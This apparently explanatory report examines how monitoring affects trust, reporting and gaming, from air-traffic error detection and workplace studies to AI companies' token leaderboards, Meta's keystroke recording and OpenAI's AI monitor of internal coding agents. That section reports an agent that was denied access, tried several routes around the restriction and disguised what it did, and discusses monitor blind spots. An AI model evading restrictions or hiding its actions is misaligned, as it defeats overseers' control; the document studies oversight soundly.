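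In 1983, before the software was fully in place, the NTSB (the federal agency that investigates transport accidents) urged the FAA to replace its punitive approach to errors so that controllers would report them fully.

Control towers and approach facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, still relied on controllers to report their own errors two decades later. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) compared them with the 20 centres that had automatic detection. The centres handled about a quarter of the traffic in 2003 but recorded 684 of the 1,185 errors, roughly four times the rate elsewhere. Controllers at centres do different work, so some of the difference may be because they make errors more often.

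The same investigation found stronger evidence at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach facility. From about 1996, supervisors there handled suspected errors by asking the controller whether the aircraft had stayed far enough apart. If the controller said yes, they closed the case without checking the radar recording. The facility declared two errors in almost six months of 2004. After a new manager ordered staff to check the recordings of every suspected error, the facility confirmed 36 in the next six months.

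Anne Whiteman, the employee who exposed the practice, largely blamed a scheme that gave controllers time off if the facility went a quarter without an error. The scheme may have helped to keep the practice going, but it cannot have started it, because it began in 2002, about six years after supervisors stopped checking the recordings. Whiteman also said that colleagues harassed her for speaking up, as one might expect when everyone can lose a day off because of a single report.

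The recordings made it harder for controllers to deny an error, but managers still decided how to classify it. The DOT Office of Inspector General later found that managers at the same facility had misclassified 62 events, blaming pilots for 39 and declaring the other 23 "non-events". They did this between November 2005 and July 2007, after the first scandal, and managers received bonuses for low numbers of controller errors, according to AIN's *FAA plans changes for error reporting* (2008). An AI company would have a similar weakness if the managers who decide which of an AI monitor's alerts count as violations also benefited from a low count.

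### Reading a change in the number of reports

A fall in reports can mean that work is safer or that staff are reporting less of what goes wrong, by Edmondson's reasoning. A rise can likewise reflect more errors or fuller reporting. Recorded operational errors in air traffic control rose 53 per cent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, including a voluntary programme that does not punish controllers for what they disclose.

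The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) used the en route centres to test whether better reporting explained the rise in recorded errors. Software at the centres had been detecting errors for years, so better reporting should have made little difference, yet their total rose by 39 per cent. The auditors concluded that controllers were probably making more errors. The increase at towers and approach facilities included 147 landings in Southern California that officials had reclassified as errors after withdrawing a waiver. Without those landings, the total at these facilities rose by about 42 per cent, close to the increase at the centres. Better reporting may therefore explain much less of the rise than the FAA thought, although stricter rules on what counted as an error complicate the comparison.

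An AI company could use its monitor in the same way, comparing voluntary reports with the monitor's steady count of events. This works only for events the monitor detects reliably, and only if the company does not change the monitor's settings. The comparison cannot show whether engineers have stopped reporting events the monitor misses.

The evidence that fear suppresses reports is reasonably good, but the evidence that bonuses for low counts do so rests more on expert opinion and cases such as Dallas. None of these studies involved an AI monitor, so it is an inference that one would have the same effect, and the effect would depend on what the employer does with the scores. Unlike the older detectors, an AI monitor could also read staff messages, and an engineer may then avoid mentioning a near miss even to a friend on the team.

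The air traffic audit also shows how much information a company could lose if staff stopped reporting voluntarily. By 2012, the FAA had automatic detection at its approach facilities as well as its centres. Even so, about half of the events that controllers reported through the voluntary programme were missing from the official database, and their facility managers did not know about them.

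## What does monitoring do to trust, and does an AI monitor differ from a human one?

An engineer who reports a near miss relies on the company not to punish them for it. Trust in an employer is this willingness to rely on it without being able to control what it does. Perceived autonomy is the feeling of having a real choice in how to do one's work. An engineer could trust the company and still feel that its AI monitor leaves no room for judgement, so trust and perceived autonomy need separate measures.

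Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree, often on a scale from 1 to 7, that the monitoring "made me feel controlled", for example. Many studies of monitoring measure only stress or job satisfaction, which indicate less precisely how people feel about their employer.

### Small average effects

Two teams have pooled the research on electronic monitoring. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Ravid and colleagues combined 73 samples, with 17,512 people, in a preliminary 2020 version of their analysis. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

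| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, preliminary | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance | 0.11, for work tasks (26 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Rule-breaking | Not included | 0.09 (11 samples) |

These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of its workers and the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11. A randomly chosen monitored worker would then be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people work under monitoring for years.

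Results also vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies, which is larger than the average correlation. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with lower stress in about a quarter of settings.

The published 2022 version of the analysis covered more than 23,000 people and found no relationship between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The preliminary version had found a small gain. Particular workplaces can do better than the average. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a pair of field studies, workers handled calls better when electronic assessments were closer together.

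The lack of an average gain doesn't contradict the hospital badge study, in which monitoring greatly increased hand cleaning, because Siegel and colleagues deliberately left out studies of hand hygiene. They did so because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined act, whereas most jobs have many parts. Opening a list of files is a single, well-defined act like hand cleaning, unlike judging a command.

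Working conditions seem to affect stress more than the presence of a monitor does. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories, where monitoring rarely affects anyone's pay. In one laboratory study, for example, students folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. The correlation with stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave feedback and about zero when it did not. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the workplace setting could explain the apparent harm from feedback.

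A 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, which Scientific American also describes, fits the same pattern. Workers who believed their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the stress, because someone with an overbearing boss may feel both stressed and watched, whatever software the company uses.

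### From lost trust to gaming

Distrust could lead to gaming in two ways. People who take monitoring as an insult, as many players did in the laboratory games on control, may care less about doing the check properly. People who don't expect a fair hearing also have more to fear from a false flag. Suppose the engineer correctly approves a trivial command in 20 seconds and the monitor marks the review as too quick. An engineer who trusts the company can leave the low score alone and explain it if anyone asks, but one who doesn't will delay the next approval and write a longer reason than it needs.

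Some evidence for this link comes from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 of them in Europe in three waves. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more worry about privacy, and these influenced whether workers complied with it, altered it or resisted it. The problem was worse when workers felt the system judged their data without context. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but workers on heavily monitored platforms may differ from other workers in other ways. Unlike the engineer, crowdworkers also seldom have a manager they know.

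In research by Wolff, White and colleagues, summarised in FAU's *Article on Electronic Performance Monitoring, Leader-Member Exchange (LMX), and Privacy Invasion published* (2024), digital control threatened people's sense of autonomy and competence, and this was associated with lower motivation and a stronger intention to quit. A good relationship with the manager softened only some of these effects, so an AI company can't assume that good relationships within a safety team will prevent them.

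### Feeling less responsible

Monitoring may also change whom people hold responsible for their own conduct. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey and an experiment that support different conclusions.

The survey covered more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose, damage property and steal office equipment. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. A company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras, so rule-breaking could have led to the monitoring.

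In the experiment, the researchers gave another 200 employees tasks and told half of them they would work under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those who expected surveillance were more likely to do so. This time, the monitoring came before the cheating. The monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. They cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

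The article gives no cheating rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The effect also may not extend to the specific rule a monitor enforces. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring with quick consequences can deter a particular offence, such as theft by restaurant staff. Siegel and colleagues' average for rule-breaking adds less support than it appears to, because it includes earlier work by Thiel's team and nearly all the data come from workplaces where workers or their colleagues reported the behaviour.

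The shift in responsibility could affect even an honest engineer's decisions. An engineer who thinks "the monitor would have flagged it" may approve a doubtful command that they would have stopped if nobody else had been checking. But the monitor scores whether the engineer followed the procedure, so it may not have assessed the command at all.

How the employer uses and explains the monitoring seems to make a large difference. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust -- and Puts Managers in a Bind* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, who were allowed to turn off their monitoring software. The productivity of the top performers fell by nearly 20 per cent when they got no explanation, but did not fall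 when they were told that this was a reward for their impressive output. The software had apparently helped to keep productivity up, but trust that the workers knew they had earned could do the same.

### AI monitors and human ones

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing AI with human monitors. In the first, 107 people recalled a time when an AI system had monitored and evaluated them, and a time when a person had. They rated their autonomy at 2.8 out of 7 under AI and 3.3 under a person. They also wanted to resist the AI more (3.5 compared with 2.9), on a scale that included trying to "game" it. The experiment did not measure whether people actually resisted, and the two memories could have come from quite different situations.

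In the next two experiments, groups on a video call invented themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them live. The feed was only an extra account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received the same complaint that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Participants then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for their park.

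In the first live experiment, with 157 students, those monitored by the supposed AI listed an average of 6.1 attractions, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. When the researchers invited feedback, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group. But the AI account had stayed in the call throughout, while the assistant came and went. The second live experiment, with 117 participants, removed that difference, and the AI group still listed fewer attractions, 6.2 compared with 7.7. The AI group also felt less autonomy, scoring 3.9 compared with 4.6.

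Less autonomy statistically explained why people complained more under AI monitoring, but not why they produced fewer ideas. They may have produced fewer because they were distracted, not because they were defiant. Every participant had a monitor, so the experiments can't show whether the AI monitor reduced output or the human monitor raised it. Some participants may also have been too polite to criticise a person.

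Every group in these experiments heard a scripted complaint that it was doing badly, however many ideas it had, which makes the experiments a useful guide to how people react to false flags. People took the complaint better from a human than from a machine, so an AI monitor that wrongly flags an engineer might cause more resentment than a manager who makes the same mistake.

In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. The researchers varied who did the analysis and whether its purpose was to evaluate the workers or to give them feedback to help them develop.

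| Purpose | Perceived autonomy under AI | Perceived autonomy under a human | Intention to quit under AI | Intention to quit under a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Development | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under AI than under a human, but the difference in their intention to quit could have been chance. When the purpose was development, neither measure differed clearly between AI and a human. Changing the AI's purpose from evaluation to development raised perceived autonomy by 0.69 points on a 7-point scale, nearly twice the 0.36-point gap between AI and human evaluators. On these figures, the engineer should care more about how the company uses the scores than about whether a machine produces them.

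A safety team can't simply call its monitoring developmental, though. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer does this and then uses the monitoring to evaluate people. A company that finds an engineer approving commands without reading them will probably have to do more than offer coaching.

Five experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the opposite preference. People were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking by humans, because they expected less judgement from it. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Raveendhran and Fast focused on tracking that people experience as information, and expected it to feel less unpleasant when people believed no human was watching. A fitness tracker, for example, is embarrassing only if someone else sees the results. When a score goes to a manager, a person sees it even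 if a machine did the tracking, and the worker may also fear that the machine has misunderstood. A compliance monitor that reports to managers is closer to this case.

An engineer might also prefer an AI monitor to a prejudiced manager. Schlund and Zitek note that people often regard algorithms as less biased than humans. Their live experiments couldn't capture this preference, because the human monitor was a research assistant with no grudges or favourites among the participants. The average reaction to AI may therefore be a poor guide to how a team would react if its members already think their manager is unfair.

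Newer AI could also change the comparison. Zitek told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the problem arises when people feel an evaluation comes "straight from the data" and they can't put it in context. The experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could follow an explanation. An engineer who can tell the monitor why a quick approval was correct, and see the score change, may resent the monitoring less.

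But reading what people write could reduce trust in another way. Ravid and colleagues propose that monitoring is most invasive when it targets thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal emails, less invasive when it targets a person's body or location, and least invasive when it targets work tasks. An AI monitor could learn a lot about fatigue from a private message to a colleague about a bad day, but such a message isn't part of the work, unlike a written reason for approving a command.

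### Would people in dangerous jobs mind less?

Most of these studies involved call centres, offices or laboratories, where nobody was in danger. People may well accept more monitoring when it protects them. Preliminary figures from Ravid and colleagues give this some support. Workers' attitudes had a correlation of −0.20 with monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses, and 0.05 with monitoring for administrative and safety purposes. The second figure comes from only three samples, and its category also includes uses such as filming a job to learn how people do it. The average correlation with stress was about the same for both purposes, so people may approve of safety monitoring and still find it stressful.

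Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. This sounds more invasive than most monitoring, but it may protect the miners themselves, since a miner who falls asleep may be the one who dies. The fall in accidents suggests the headbands are useful, but it doesn't show that the miners were happy to wear them.

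Drivers also risk their own lives, and some object strongly. Scientific American describes a 2023 class action in which three current or former Amazon delivery drivers in Colorado complained of excessive AI-assisted surveillance and of quotas that made it hard to take necessary breaks. Amazon asked for arbitration and pointed out that outside contractors employ the drivers. The case is still open. According to Thiel and colleagues, Amazon uses data from drivers' phones both to monitor efficiency and to identify unsafe driving. A driver who could lose work because of the efficiency monitoring has little reason to appreciate the safety monitoring.

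An engineer who reviews an AI agent's commands has less reason than the miner to see the monitor as protection, because a bad approval is more likely to harm the company's systems, its customers or the public than to harm the engineer. But the engineer also depends on other reviewers, and may be glad that someone checks their work. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* argues that surveillance can build trust as well as erode it.

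These reactions may also change over time. Cornelius König, who worked on the meta-analysis with Siegel, told Scientific American that workers often improve briefly under monitoring and then return to their routines. König's 2025 review of the research cites growing evidence that even body cameras don't change how police officers behave in the long run. People might get used to the indignity of being monitored as well as the incentive to take more care, but experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether they do. If the resentment outlasted the extra care, the company could end up with less trust and reviews that are no safer than before, even if the monitor looked worthwhile in its first months.

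## How have staff at AI companies responded to being measured?

In 2026, journalists reported how some staff at AI companies reacted to being measured for reasons other than safety compliance. Engineers at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft inflated counts of their AI use, and Meta employees organised against software that recorded their keystrokes. Most of these accounts come from leaked memos and anonymous employees, so they are better evidence of what people did than of how many did it.

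### Counting how much people use AI

Several large technology companies wanted their engineers to use AI more, and measured their use in tokens, the chunks of text that an AI model processes. A token is about four characters, so a short question takes about 30 tokens. An engineer who leaves AI agents running all day uses far more.

The best-known leaderboard was "Claudeonomics", which a Meta employee built independently. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest AI users titles such as "Token Legend", as Munis reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (2026). Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their totals.

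Engineers told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, how they raised their measured AI use. One at Microsoft asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to release, and gave it work they could have done faster by hand. This engineer was fairly new to the company, worried about their job, and did not want to look like someone who used "too little AI". They had no interest in topping the leaderboard.

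At Salesforce, a widget showed developers how much they had spent on AI coding tools and the minimum the company expected. Another tool showed what each colleague had spent, and many developers aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone spent 5 per cent more than the previous week's average, the average would double in about 14 weeks, even if nobody needed the extra tokens.

Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several feared managers were watching the counts anyway, and that some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The fear seems reasonable, because another employee told the technology news site 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

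Both leaderboards have since closed. Meta's closed two days after the press reported on it. A notice said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee who ran it had closed it without being asked. Gergely suspected that Meta had realised how much waste it caused. Amazon said its leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected it had really closed because of cheating and cost.

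None of these counts measured safety compliance. Engineers may feel less guilty about wasting tokens than about faking a safety check, so they might game a compliance score less. But the leaderboards show that salaried staff can still be tempted to game a measure. Truck drivers risked losing a day's pay if they drove less, while the Microsoft engineer feared losing a job. Amazon's experience suggests that staff may not believe a promise that a score has no consequences.

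The report most closely linked to safety comes from Meta, where an engineer told Gergely that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some service outages, as if a developer had cared more about the amount of code than its quality. This is only the engineer's impression, but if it is right, a measured task drew effort away from an unmeasured one.

An AI monitor that read the prompts might have caught the crudest gaming. Meta employees could open one another's prompts, and engineers said these showed that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. The Microsoft engineer's tricks would be harder to catch, because a question about documentation looks like ordinary work and only the engineer knows that they could have looked up the answer faster.

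Shopify had an earlier leaderboard, which it renamed a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are doing, and the company cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps. Gergely thinks this worked because anyone wasting tokens would have had an embarrassing conversation. The evidence that it worked comes mainly from Thawar, who has an interest in the programme looking good.

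Some managers may not have minded the extra AI use. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted more AI use to produce training data for its next coding model. A company can benefit from inflated usage in this way, but it gains nothing comparable from a safety check that nobody did.

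### Recording keystrokes to train AI

In April 2026, Meta began openly collecting its employees' activity as training data so that AI agents could learn how people use computers. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers and took occasional screenshots, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). It did not measure safety compliance. Common Dreams reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff the company was not using the data for surveillance or performance tracking.

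Meta employees could not opt out of the data collection at first, and many objected. Some put up flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition, as Bansal reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (2026). The petition, which reasonableklout shared as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, said that Meta had let some executives opt out and had not produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. It also said that the software would inevitably collect health information and other sensitive data.

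More than 1,500 people had signed by the beginning of June, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Meta then made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, as Paul reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). In the memo announcing the changes, Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company remained confident in its privacy protections, which had passed "several layers of risk review".

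Sixteen days later, Meta discovered that people across the company could access data from the programme. An employee had filed a formal security report, according to Quartz (2026). Internal documents listed private conversations, full transcriptions and "people & performance data" among the exposed records, as Ticong reported in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after its first fix failed. The company said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly.

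Bosworth later said that a researcher had put the data somewhere it wasn't supposed to go, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He also said that people were allowed to opt out because the models needed more varied data rather than more of the same. Kasriel's memo had instead attributed the concessions to employees' concerns, so it is unclear how much the petition achieved by itself.

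In mid-September the programme was still suspended and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It has not explained how it used the data it had already collected.

The signatures equal about 2 per cent of Meta's staff, but more people may have objected. Signatories gave their names, and one worker organising a union in London asked Bansal for anonymity for fear of reprisals. That worker said colleagues had once accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay, but now faced "invasive monitoring" as well.

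Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May, so it is hard to tell how much the recording damaged trust. Bosworth called morale "probably one of the worst it's ever been", but the layoffs could explain much of that. The layoffs may also have changed how employees resist. The reader who replied to Shlegeris's proposal for AI security monitoring expected engineers to threaten to leave for a competitor, which is a weaker threat when many companies are cutting jobs. Engineers with rare skills in AI safety may still be able to make that threat.

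Reports of the protest describe petitions, flyers and angry posts, but give no sign that employees fed the software false data. They had little reason to, because the software didn't score them. If an AI monitor scored compliance, staff would have the same reasons to resent being recorded, and they could also try to raise their scores.

The exposure matters for safety monitoring because Meta lost control of the data by accident. An AI company may sincerely promise its engineers that only the safety team will see the records of their reviews, but a researcher who copies those records to the wrong place can break the promise for everyone. Engineers who have seen this happen may leave out of their written reasons anything they wouldn't want the whole company to read, such as "I was too tired to follow this script".

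Resentment did not stop everyone from reporting problems, though. The employee who reported the exposed data did what a company would hope for, even though many colleagues wanted the programme to end. But this report was easy to make because it protected the employee's colleagues and supported the petition's warning, whereas an engineer who reports their own near miss may have something to lose.

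### Tracing leaks through staff messages

OpenAI has reportedly used AI to find out who leaks information to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relies on a report by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The model finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

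It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the account does not describe how employees responded. Leak tracing is not safety monitoring, but it could discourage safety reports because the tool traces published information back to everyone who had seen it.

Suppose 60 people can open a file about an AI agent that deleted customer data, and five of them have written to colleagues that the company is downplaying the incident. A newspaper then publishes the story. The tool lists all 60, but investigators would probably start with the five who complained, even if the source had never written about it. An engineer who foresees this has a reason not to raise the problem in writing, or not to open the file at all. The company then loses an internal warning from someone who never intended to talk to a journalist.

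The same fear could discourage anonymous reports. If a security tool can search staff messages, an engineer may worry that it could match details in a report to something they wrote earlier. That worry could stop them from reporting even if the company never runs such a search.

Companies do have good reasons to guard their secrets. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to defend against insider threats (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). A search that starts only after a leak is also less intrusive than an AI system that reads every message as it arrives.

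A company could, in principle, trace leaks to the press without interfering with protected safety reports. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects staff who manage risk when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their supervisors or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not when they report them to journalists. This distinction may not reassure an engineer, because the same documents could support both a leak and a lawful report. Kodama and Chen suggest that staff consult a lawyer before making a disclosure, even through internal channels, which someone with a vague worry about an agent is unlikely to do.

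### Who checks the people who handle the flags?

OpenAI also uses AI to monitor the coding agents its employees work with. The system checks the agents' behaviour, so this is not a study of staff compliance either, but it is close to the running example. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), an AI monitor reads each session, including the employee's messages and the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. It looks for signs that the agent went against what the user wanted or broke the company's security and compliance rules, rates how serious each problem is, and sends suspicious cases to people on the safety and security teams.

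In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real session reached the highest level. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction and disguised what it was doing. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

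The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately, and others. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported only five incidents, a monitor that misses 45 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all five. If they had reported 100, a monitor that misses just 3 per cent would have about the same chance of catching them all. Even a large number of reports could make the monitor look better than it is, since employees probably report the most obvious incidents, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in ordinary work.

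Those reports are therefore valuable even when the monitor has already caught the incident, because the company can use them to test the monitor. If employees stop reporting incidents they assume the monitor has caught, the company is less likely to notice when the monitor starts missing some.

The people who review the alerts could also become careless, like Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Their workload looks manageable, at fewer than ten moderate alerts per working day across the teams. But if a reviewer dismisses an alert without reading the session, perhaps nobody will ever read it. Tarre describes tests of how well the monitor detects sabotage, but none of how well reviewers judge its alerts.

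OpenAI may already have the data for such a test, because it knows which alerts come from its staff's deliberate tests and could check whether reviewers took them as seriously as they should have. This would work only if reviewers could not tell the tests from real incidents. The high share of tests is also a problem, because a reviewer who has seen many may assume the next alert is one too.

Managers could also use the records to judge the employees whose sessions the monitor reads. The records contain each engineer's requests to the agent, so a manager could search them for engineers who tell agents to work around restrictions. There is no sign that OpenAI does this. It would require a policy change but little new technology. Engineers who expected that change might word their requests more carefully without making the requests any safer.

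### Laws that rely on what staff report

AI companies have more and more reason to produce records showing that their staff follow safety procedures. The table summarises three sets of rules, as Kodama and Chen describe them. The rules concern the companies' conduct, and Kodama and Chen offer no evidence on how staff respond to them.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Some other requirements |
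|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, already in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and let risk staff report dangers anonymously |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Developers must publish a more detailed framework than California requires |
| EU Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies that sign must analyse the causes of incidents and give risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly |

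Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If an AI company's framework promises that an engineer will review every risky command, a skipped review could become a legal problem as well as a safety one. The company would then want evidence that the reviews took place, and an AI monitor could supply it cheaply. The risk of a fine could also push the company to make vaguer promises, which are easier to keep and harder to check.

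The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and the company often depends on its staff to discover it. The New York law will allow only 72 hours, which leaves much less time to establish what happened. If an engineer spends two days wondering whether to tell a manager about something, the company's deadline doesn't start during those two days, but the delay defeats the purpose of the 72-hour rule.

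Companies would not have to report many near misses to the authorities. SB 53's reportable incidents include deaths and injuries from loss of control, and cases where a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls. They would not normally include a destructive command that an engineer stopped in time, so the company would still depend on the engineer to mention it. Someone also has to decide whether an agent that disguised its actions was deceptively subverting controls or just trying too hard to finish a task. At the Dallas approach facility, managers who made similar decisions about air traffic errors classified dozens of them wrongly.

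SB 53 gives staff some protection if they disagree with such a decision. Large developers must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who anonymously reports a danger, and all employees in California are protected from retaliation if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and tell a government agency. An engineer who distrusts the company's leak tracing may find these protections reassuring, if they know about them. SB 53 requires developers to tell risk staff about their rights, but an engineer who reviews commands as a small part of another job may not count as risk staff.

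Outside auditors will soon look at these records too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

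Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. Until then, a new safety team would probably give its auditor whatever the company already measures. A compliance score that covers every review is easy to hand over, while showing that the engineers had judged the commands well would take much longer.

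## How far can gaming mislead those who rely on the monitor?

An outside auditor who receives only a compliance score can't tell how much of it comes from careful reviews and how much from gaming. The arithmetic below shows how large the error can be. Its numbers about engineers are made up for illustration, except those from Anthropic's experiment.

### A rising score and worsening reviews

Let t be actual compliance, and g the share of failures that staff disguise well enough to pass. The monitor counts the work that people properly did plus the disguised failures:

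recorded compliance = t + (1 − t)g

Suppose engineers properly do 70 per cent of the required steps and disguise 10 per cent of their failures. Recorded compliance is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 73 per cent. A year later, under more pressure to score well, they properly do 65 per cent of the steps and disguise 80 per cent of their failures. Recorded compliance is now 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80, or 93 per cent, a rise of 20 percentage points even though actual compliance has fallen by 5.

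A manager who sees 93 per cent can't work backwards without knowing g. Actual compliance is 93 per cent if nobody disguises anything, 86 per cent if staff disguise half of their failures, and only 30 per cent if they disguise nine-tenths. (The formula assumes no false flags, which would lower the recorded figure.)

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid human auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the auditors' readings with those of independent technicians who arrived unannounced. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found 59 per cent of plants over it. Actual compliance was therefore about 41 per cent, and the formula gives a g of about 0.88.

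Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the technicians'. Pollution varies from day to day, so some plants may have passed one visit and failed the other, but that doesn't explain this difference. The regulator already believed the reports were inaccurate and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so a clean plant gained little from an honest report.

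The researchers then changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at a random half of the plants. The auditors' readings there were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those at the other plants, yet average pollution was lower. Anyone who read only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had increased pollution.

### Fewer reports of more incidents

Underreporting can also make safety appear to improve while it is getting worse. If incidents rise from 100 to 120 a year while the share that staff report falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the company receives 36 reports instead of 60, and unreported incidents rise from 40 to 84. With the reported share halved, incidents would have to more than double for the number of reports to rise.

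Engineers who fear a low score have a reason both to hide that they skimped on reviews and to keep quiet about near misses. A manager who sees compliance up by 20 points and incident reports down by 40 per cent might therefore be wrong to think each figure confirms the other. Their agreement would be reassuring only if the two measures would go wrong for different reasons, and here the same fear could distort both.

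### Two checks that fail together

Suppose the AI monitor also looks for dangerous commands that the engineer approved, and that the engineer and the monitor each miss 20 per cent of dangerous commands. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the engineer has learned what the monitor looks for and checks only that, both can miss the same 20 per cent, in which case the monitor catches nothing that the engineer missed.

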